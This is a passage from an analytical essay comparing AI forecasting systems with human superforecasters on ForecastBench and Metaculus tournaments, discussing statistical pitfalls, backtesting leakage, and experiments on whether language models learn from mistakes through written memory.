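The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a tournament that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who proved exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. Every two weeks the organisers issue 500 yes-or-no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), explain that half are **dataset questions**, which a program generates from databases using fixed templates. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period, and another whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are **market questions**, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants on the main leaderboard see the market price for each market question, which is the probability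 the platform's users gave about ten days before the forecasts were due.

Systems that join at different times answer different questions, so plain Brier scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. The organisers therefore subtract a measure of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the squared error of the market price m on the day the forecast was due:

Adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

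Suppose the market probability was 90%, an adviser's forecast was 80%, and the event happened. The adviser's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03, meaning the adviser did worse than the market. On another question, the market probability was 30%, the adviser's forecast was 40%, and the event happened. The adviser's squared error is 0.36 and the market's is 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.13. The first forecast has the better Brier score, but only the second improved on the market.

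For dataset questions, which have no market price, the organisers fit a statistical model in which each squared error is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. If forecasters A and B answered one set of questions, and B and C answered another, the organisers can use the model to compare A with C through B.

New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, so that enough of their questions have resolved. This makes the rankings steadier, but they still change. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous, independent analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, cites figures from the institute showing that, on market questions, about 30% of the systems in the top quarter at 50 days later drop out of it.

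Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown scores as a **Brier Index**. If A is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the questions, then

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. Like the Brier score, the index doesn't measure calibration alone.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, had 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

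Part of GPT-4.5's score came from the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price.

By January 2026, outside teams had entered systems that could search for news, and the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes the two leading systems. xAI averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model, which could search the web. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks each question into smaller ones, retrieves recent news, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning. If the result differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it again. That review improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap. Cassi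 said it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because current models are already broadly well calibrated. This is the company's own finding, and it concerns systems that research each question, which most of the overconfident models in the controlled tests didn't do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

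A p-value here is the chance that two equally accurate forecasters would finish at least as far apart, in the same direction, as these two did. A p-value of 0.41 means the gap is about a quarter of its standard error, and 0.14 to 0.16 means it is about one standard error. Neither gap would be unusual between equally accurate forecasters, or between unequal ones if the tournament had few questions. With very few questions, almost anyone would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. If the superforecasters were really better by 0.01 and the measured gap had a standard error of 0.01, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 74% of the time.

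To support a claim that two forecasters are equal, researchers have to decide in advance how small a gap they will ignore, then show that every plausible gap is smaller than that. If the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, they need about 860 shared questions to show that the average gap is within 0.01 either way, even if the two forecasters are exactly equal. The superforecasters and the latest systems have not answered any of the same questions. The institute was suitably careful, calling parity likely and saying that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

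### Tests against fresh human forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series called FutureEval in which people and AI bots answer the same new questions. Its spring 2026 tournament had 99 shared questions. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their past accuracy, had three days to answer each one. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so any luck in those results did not inflate the bot team's score.

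The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means b was about 18% lower than h. The table shows the average scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest. The last interval is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935.

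| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus warned readers not to treat the spring result as a tie. The summer score is closer to zero, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence of equality. The spring interval is narrow enough to be useful on its own. At its lower end, the bots would typically give 57% to an outcome the Pros gave 60%, a difference that would change few decisions.

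An average near zero can hide differences in how often and by how much each side wins. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. On a logarithmic score, a large win usually means the other side gave a low probability to what happened. The averages also leave out the worst numeric forecasts, because the platform rejects any that put almost no probability within the allowed range. People can't submit such forecasts either, but a bot that produces one avoids a bad score, and a user who asked the same bot for advice would have no filter to catch it.

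Individual Pros and bots were less evenly matched than the teams. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Large teams of bots did not necessarily do well. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to the public. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in combined funding.

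The human entrants were not necessarily the best available, and the questions covered only about four months. The Cup also rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which may favour a program that runs continuously over a person who checks the questions once a week. A user may value that, but it is not the same as better judgement at a given moment. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

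### The human baseline from 2024

The most persistent objection to ForecastBench concerns its human scores, which come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that AI systems keep improving while this human standard stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI, but anyone can check most of its criticisms against the benchmark's documents.

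The human forecasters also worked under poor conditions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that they had little time to answer many questions and did not work in teams, although research on superforecasters finds that teams do better. About eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work. One Forecasting Research Institute reader made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with a crowd's median was unfair because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. That complaint applied to GPT-4.5 in 2025 but applies less to Cassi, whose system is a small group of models.

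In its defence, the institute cites the difficulty adjustment. In its simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The institute accepts that the link to 2024 weakens with time. FutureEval provides better support for parity, because its human forecasts are new, its Pros could discuss each question, and it still found only a small gap. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros led every tournament by a large margin, which was true of the 2024 and 2025 results but no longer is.

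The Brier Index can also be confusing because it depends on how hard the questions are. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and could not have got worse. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in C, the average difficulty of the questions. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173 throughout, so the adjusted score is the figure to compare across dates.

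The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by the start of December.

### Many entrants and visible prices

With hundreds of entrants, one may pass the superforecasters by luck, as a survey participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) predicted. Early results show how this can happen. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three had dropped below. But in July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board. Related systems tend to be lucky together, so these are not 17 separate confirmations, but the July result is harder to attribute to one lucky entrant.

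Dominus tested whether forecasters on the main leaderboard add anything to the market price, using the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions each. 442 entrants scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, two scored significantly better than the price: Cassi's system, by 0.022 per question, and the superforecasters, by 0.017. Luck alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entrants that might be as good as the market.

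Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be tested without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the standard before there were any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it led on some of the same results. Cassi leads the superforecasters on market questions by only 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012 if their errors are independent.

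The adjusted scores compare the 442 with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This made the test a little harder than Dominus suggests in describing the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 75% did no better than they would have done by copying the older price. Room to improve on the market was also limited, since about half of the questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

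The institute tests its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to news, so their results without the price probably understate what a system with a search tool can do.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because a system might reach the same figure independently. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. *Not So Fast* also describes a test by the *Financial Times*, in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system matched the market's accuracy, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently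 beaten the market on such decisions. The central bank meets eight times a year, so the test covered about fourteen decisions, too few to show much about either the system or the superforecasters. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from another forecasting vendor, found that leading models added almost nothing to market prices over 25 ForecastBench rounds. Superforecasters added far more in the single round with public human data.

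How much this matters depends on who is using the adviser. An investor can see the market price for free, so an adviser that repeats it is worthless to them. Someone deciding whether to open a shop in Leeds has no market price to consult, and would gain a lot from an adviser as accurate as a market. But if the adviser could see market prices when it earned its score, the score doesn't show that it would be as accurate without them.

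### Backtesting on past questions

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers also use **backtesting**, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. A developer can run thousands of questions in an afternoon, change the instructions, and run them all again. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget how an election turned out. The *Hindustan Times* reports that start-ups use backtesting to learn which changes would have improved their past forecasts. Developers can go further and train a model on resolved questions.

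The results are trustworthy only if no information from after the event reaches the system. Such **leakage** can come from the model's own knowledge or a search engine, as in the examples from Paleka and colleagues. A small leak can distort a comparison. If a system with a true Brier score of 0.100 finds the answer to one question in ten, its score on those questions falls to about zero and its average falls to about 0.090. That apparent gain of 0.010 is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

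The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Someone who writes questions about 2023 today may well ask whether Silicon Valley Bank will fail, because it did, and is unlikely to ask about the thousands of banks that survived. A system can exploit this pattern by guessing "yes" on any question about an obscure bank. Questions written before the event avoid this problem, but not the other two.

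When many versions of a bot are tested on the same past questions, the best score is partly due to luck, even without leakage. In a Metaculus survey, bot makers advised one another to backtest on real resolved questions but to distrust naive backtests. A reasonable compromise is to choose a version by backtesting, then count only its live tournament results as its track record.

### From forecasts to advice

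Tournament questions are narrower than most requests for advice. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, whereas Good Judgment's clients usually want a range of outcomes with reasons. FutureEval also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions. In spring the bots scored 3.47 higher than the Pros on numeric questions and 5.02 lower on multiple choice, but these results cover only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

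*Telling the Future* observes that the probability of a single outcome is rarely enough for decision makers to choose what to do, since they also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. AI systems could make answers to such follow-up questions affordable. According to the *Hindustan Times*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that another start-up, Mantic, already supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy in tournaments carries over to that kind of work.

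**Conditional forecasts** give the probability of one event if another happens, such as a fall in sales if a shop raises its prices. In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. A track record of conditional forecasts is also slow to build, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If one condition in ten comes true, a record of 784 scored forecasts requires 7,840 questions.

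**Causal forecasts** are harder still. A government that asks what will happen if it adopts a policy wants to know the policy's effects, and a correct conditional forecast can mislead it. Suppose a country's economy has a 40% chance of being bad before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct forecast is then a 49% chance of a bad economy a year later if the opposition wins and a 29% chance if the government wins. The election result has no effect on the economy. The forecasts differ because the opposition is more likely to win when the economy is already bad.

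The remedy is to forecast each case separately. If the economy is bad before the election, the chance that it is bad afterwards is 70% whichever side wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Real questions involve many such background factors, and ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten notes that asking people to forecast every combination would be absurd, but using an AI system would be only a bit expensive. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on listing the right factors.

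Tournaments can't score causal forecasts, because nobody can see how the same year would have gone under a different government. The institute's alternative is to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times from each version. The difference between the two sets of outcomes is the decision's true effect, which they can compare with an AI system's forecast. They have not reported results yet. Because the game is far simpler than a real economy, the most useful finding would be how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, if the drop is similar in the real world.

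There is hardly any track record on long-range questions. Some ForecastBench questions look ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range. Accuracy normally falls as forecasts look further ahead. The *Hindustan Times* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Nobody has measured the same decline in AI systems over periods of years. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) invites AI systems to enter a contest on events in 2027. The contest has a longer horizon than the Cup, but its roughly 35 questions will be enough to distinguish only forecasters of very unequal skill.

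Good average results can also hide errors on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but showed a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The study concerned human crowds, but an AI system that leans on market prices would probably share whatever bias those prices have.

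### Forecasts of AI progress

Astral Codex Ten says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

That forecast now looks like a miss. On 26 November the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. A question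 about whether a problem is solved in 2026 could therefore resolve "yes" even though the prize could not be awarded that year.

One event happening after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance is weak evidence against the forecaster, since this happens to a calibrated forecaster in about one of every twenty such forecasts. The repeated errors need an explanation, and there are two main ones.

Some experts treat forecasts that underestimated AI progress as a single correlated error. If progress was faster than expected for one underlying reason, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science would all have been too low, and a hundred misses would count for little more than one. They expect the errors to even out later.

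Others blame the method good forecasters usually use, which is to start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly for the present. This works for elections and wars, but it may fail in a field where capabilities rise steadily with computing power. Forecasters who extrapolate such trends may do better here, although extrapolation usually makes forecasts less accurate.

Correlation explains errors on questions open at the same time more easily than errors repeated year after year. Forecasters learned the results for 2023 before forecasting 2024, and could have raised their estimates. If each year's error were equally likely to go either way, five underestimates in a row, from 2022 to 2026, would happen about 3% of the time. Forecasts about ForecastBench also suggest a fault in method. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's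 human score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. The straight-line projection from October 2025 gave a date of November 2026, and AI likely matched the human score in July. Because AI has not yet beaten that score, neither survey forecast has failed, but the straight-line projection has been closer so far.

The evidence that forecasters err in only one direction is weaker than a list of misses suggests, because people who compile such lists look for misses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that several influential forecasts erred in the other direction, greatly overestimating the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. Both patterns may be real, with some forecasters too cautious about test scores and mathematical proofs and others too bold about everyday work.

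Someone who wants an AI adviser's help with AI policy can't easily correct for this. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's researchers whether telling a system to assume fast AI progress would help. They said the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Answering a conditional question, such as whether a policy would help if very powerful AI arrived by 2030, requires the skill that AI systems were weak at in the last published comparison.

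## Experiments on learning from mistakes

Leading forecasters kept underestimating AI progress even after they had seen each year's results. AI advisers can also get feedback without learning from it.

### Three ways to correct an error

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with jaw pain and nausea to rest, and she replies that a doctor has since diagnosed a heart attack. The chatbot can change its answer within that conversation, but the correction doesn't carry over to others, so the next woman with the same symptoms is also told to rest.

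Some systems also keep written memory. The model writes a note, such as "jaw pain with nausea can be a heart attack", and the system adds it to later conversations. The model itself doesn't change, so the improvement lasts only while the note stays accurate and the system keeps it and retrieves it when relevant.

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the correction reaches every user without any notes and lasts until later training undoes it. Retraining is expensive, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* that many models are closed to outsiders or hard to update without regressions, which are new failures on cases the model used to get right. Written memory avoids these problems, so many researchers now work on it.

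Only written memory and retraining can leave a lasting improvement. Correction within a conversation still matters to the user in that conversation, and it was the first of the three methods to attract serious doubt.

### Correction within a conversation

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models could not reliably fix their own reasoning without outside help. A model that rechecks its answer has no new evidence, so it may abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

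Newer models can gain something from criticising their own answers, but they gain about three times as much from the best outside feedback. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models attempt the same problem up to 20 times, with all their earlier attempts in view. Across six sets of problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average score was 66.8% with no feedback, 71.0% when the models criticised their own answers, and 79.3% with the best outside feedback, such as the result of running a program or a message that the answer was wrong.

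Some of that outside information nearly gives away the answer. If a person is told "wrong" after each miss on a question with four options, they will find the right one by the fourth attempt even if they know nothing about the subject.

Tu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini and o4-mini with feedback that was the same whatever the models answered. The table gives the two models' average scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the last column, the final answer is the one most of the early attempts agreed on.

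| Feedback after each attempt | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own criticism | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Always "incorrect" | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| Always "correct" | 77.6% | 77.8% |

Tu and colleagues highlight that the models scored 80.3% when always told they were wrong and 79.4% with their own criticism, but only the higher figure includes voting. With voting in both conditions, the scores differ by less than one question. Without voting, the models scored 3.4 points lower when always told "incorrect" than with their own criticism. So the content of the criticism seems to matter when the model has to settle on one answer, but voting over several attempts can make up for a message that contains no information.

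The same test on competition mathematics suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply trying again. o4-mini scored 73.3% when always told it was right, which did little to prompt a search for mistakes. It scored 83.3% when always told it was wrong and 91.1% with its own criticism.

All these scores are for the best of 20 rounds, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. Picking the best round inflates the score, and a user can't know which round to stop at.

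The researchers also collected 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right, and had GPT-5 classify the reasons. It attributed 47.7% of the corrections to the feedback. The sample leaves out cases in which models abandoned a right answer, which are needed to work out whether reconsidering helps overall.

### How to test for lasting improvement

A sound test of written memory has to separate learning from luck, extra effort and easier cases. It can go as follows:

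1. Run the system several times on stored cases with known answers, and record its answers and stated confidence. Several runs are necessary because a single wrong answer may be bad luck.
2. Give it a stream of other cases, one at a time. After each answer, tell it the truth and let it update its notes.
3. Run identical copies through the same stream under the three control conditions in the table below.
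4. Freeze the notes, so that the test itself can't teach the system anything, and test every copy on the stored cases, on the errors it made in the stream, and on new cases that resemble them.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Memory wiped after every case | Changes that would have happened without notes |
| False feedback | Gains from being prompted to reconsider, whatever the prompt |
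| Extra attempts without feedback | Gains from more computation |

The **repeat-error rate** is the share of past errors that the adviser makes again when the same or a similar case returns. It should be lower with memory than in every control. Accuracy on similar new cases shows whether the adviser has learned something general or only stored particular answers, and accuracy on cases it used to get right shows whether the new notes do harm. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy before and after the notes are added shows whether its calibration has improved.

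In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 100 stored cases in January, receives feedback for five months, and answers the same 100 again in June.

| | Cases | Right in January | Right in June | January errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colds and sore throats | 90 | 72 | 84 | 4 of 18 |
| Jaw pain with nausea | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| All | 100 | 73 | 85 | 13 of 27 |

The chatbot's overall accuracy has risen by 12 points. It fixed 14 errors but now gets two colds wrong that it got right in January, so it gained 12 right answers overall. A developer might report that the chatbot learns from its mistakes, even though it has corrected none of its errors on jaw pain.

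Even the 14 corrections may not all be due to learning. Suppose a copy with no memory repeats only 19 of the 27 errors in June, because its answers vary from day to day. Eight of the errors would then have disappeared anyway, so the notes would account for about six of the 14 corrections.

Wu and colleagues build this comparison into the memory. Their system answers a question with and without its notes, and scores the notes only on the difference in results. If both answers are right, the notes get no credit, so a useless note can't build up a high score from easy questions.

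### Notes that follow a patient

*LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for written memory, from tests on hospital records, weather and share prices. In the hospital task, a model predicts the main diagnosis at a patient's next visit, then learns the true diagnosis and rewrites its notes before making the next prediction. The notes have a maximum length, so the model has to revise or drop old material. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 55.2% of the first-choice diagnoses were right, compared with 43.4% for a method that added a summary of each visit and never revised those summaries.

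After a wrong prediction, the next one was right 54.8% of the time. Lu and colleagues call this recovery from error, but it doesn't measure how often a system repeats a mistake, because the next visit is a new case and may involve a different illness. The ten models they tested had overall accuracies from 34% to 64%, so a system could be right on the next visit about half the time without having learned anything from its last mistake. Comparing each system with a copy whose memory had been wiped would show how much of the 54.8% came from the notes. Because the notes concern one patient, the result also doesn't show that learning from an error with one patient prevents the same error with another.

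The system also depended on learning the true diagnosis, which a medical chatbot rarely does. When a language model's criticism replaced the true diagnosis, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 30.8%, well below the 43.4% for uncorrected summaries and hardly above the 28.0% that the model scored from the latest visit alone. On share prices, the version with criticism had a higher average error (1.545) than a model with no memory (1.499), which contradicts Lu and colleagues' description of it as clearly better than having no memory.

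Self-criticism worked better for Tu and colleagues, perhaps because of the subject. A model can often check a calculation by doing it another way, but it needs more facts about the patient to check a diagnosis.

### Notes that get worse with use

Even with perfect feedback, more experience can make a model's notes worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They started with 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When it wrote lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it went on solving every puzzle. When it revised its notes after each puzzle instead, it solved only 52.6% of them by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54%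 as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but the results show that this is roughly the share it solved.)

Choosing puzzles that the model has just solved exaggerates the fall, because some of those successes were lucky. A larger repeat of the experiment gives a fairer starting point. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without notes in at least one of ten runs. In an average run, the model solved 58.5% of them without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Selecting puzzles by lucky successes can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the researchers chose the puzzles before either measurement.

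To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles and changed only what it could do with its notes.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its notes freely | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep full records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

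Forbidding rewriting recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well brought the recovery to 26.8. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But the influence of old notes on new ones seems to matter at least as much, because hiding the old notes added 20 points after rewriting had already stopped. A model that reads a mistaken lesson while writing the next one may build on the mistake. No experiment can completely separate the two causes, because a model can't rewrite notes it can't see.

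Full records did best, which suggests that they contained useful information that the model lost in summarising. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern across repeated attempts at the same problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 60.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems when given all its earlier attempts, but 50.0% and 56.7% with two methods that condensed them.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the lessons go wrong. The model merges puzzles that only look alike, leaves out the conditions under which a lesson holds, or ties a lesson too closely to the examples it has seen. In one test, they repeatedly gave it puzzles of a single kind. It still solved exact copies but failed on simple variations. A test that reused only the original puzzles would not have revealed this failure.

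Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the prompt's length was not the main problem.

The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their notes however they liked for 400 steps, then tested them on new puzzles. Compared with having no notes, GPT-5.5 fell from 78% to 68% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 28% to 18%. GLM 5.2 ended where it began, at 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 48%. There were 50 test puzzles, so each of these changes amounts to four or five puzzles and could be chance. The researchers emphasise the larger falls from each model's peak, but a peak picked out afterwards is partly luck.

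### How a deleted error can return

Deleting a bad note may not remove the error it caused. Suppose a household robot has a false note that keys are always in the kitchen. It searches the kitchen first, then finds the keys in the hall. Someone deletes the note, but the record of the search remains. When the robot later writes lessons from its successful searches, it may again conclude that it should look for keys in the kitchen first.

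Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026). Their remedy is to store only records of what happened. For each new task, the system finds similar records and may use them to write guidance, which it discards afterwards.

They compared this with other kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Three models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the models on separate tasks. These are the average success rates after the last round:

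| What the system kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, so the losses Zhang and colleagues found are not inevitable. But adding stored lessons to the records made the results worse.

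The system with temporary guidance also had a method for using past results to choose what kind of guidance to write, which may account for some of its lead. A better comparison keeps that method and changes only whether the system stores the guidance afterwards. Discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points in all four combinations of model and task that Wang and colleagues tried.

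The evidence that errors reproduce is less direct. Wang and colleagues flagged notes whose use was associated with lower success, then traced which later notes came from records made while a flagged note was in use. In most of the six settings, these later notes were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But some notes may be used more often in difficult tasks, which would make both them and the notes that came from them look harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't establish a cause.

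A small experiment directly tested the effect of false lessons. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model, attempted the same 30 tasks three times. It succeeded on 23% with no lessons, 40% with useful lessons and 20% with false ones. The difference between no lessons and false lessons is one task, so the experiment provides some evidence that useful lessons help but almost none that false lessons do harm.

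### Testing a lesson before storing it

A system can also check each lesson before it enters the memory. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, published in November, require every proposed lesson to state when it applies, what the system should do differently and how to check the result. Suppose a shop's chatbot proposes to offer a refund whenever a customer reports a damaged item. The system tries out the lesson temporarily on three kinds of cases:

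- 8 cases in which it should help, such as other damaged items.
- 16 cases designed to catch it going too far, such as damage reported after the refund period has ended.
- 16 cases that the system already handles correctly.

With the default settings, the system stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first set by at least three points, fails in at most 5% of the second set, and lowers the average score on the third by at most one point. If a useful lesson fails only in some identifiable situation, the system can narrow the lesson's conditions once and retest it.

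In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 helped in the cases they were meant for but did too much damage elsewhere, failing on average in 22.8% of the cases designed to detect such damage. A system that kept every lesson that seemed to help would also have stored these 101.

Tang and colleagues then removed one part of the procedure at a time. Without the cases designed to catch overreach, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Without the archive of solved cases, the average damage to those cases rose from 1.3% to 5.2%. Overall success on a set of web tasks fell less, from 39.8% to 37.4% without the overreach cases and to 38.2% without the archive. Someone who looked only at overall success could easily have missed the rise in harmful lessons.

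These comparisons are more reliable than the paper's main table, in which many of the rival methods run on different underlying models.

Sixteen is also a small number of cases for catching a harmful lesson. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, which is over the limit, so a lesson has to pass every case. Even then, its true failure rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 cases without a failure.

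The procedure also needs a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. When a language model's judgement replaced the tests, success on the web tasks fell to 36.7%. Wang and colleagues had mixed results with a similar filter, which used GPT-5.5 to select the lessons to keep. The filter raised the success rate of a lessons-only memory on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved lessons to their own system lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A medical chatbot could use written cases for which doctors have agreed on the answer, but someone has to write enough cases to cover each new lesson.

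### Retraining on resolved forecasts

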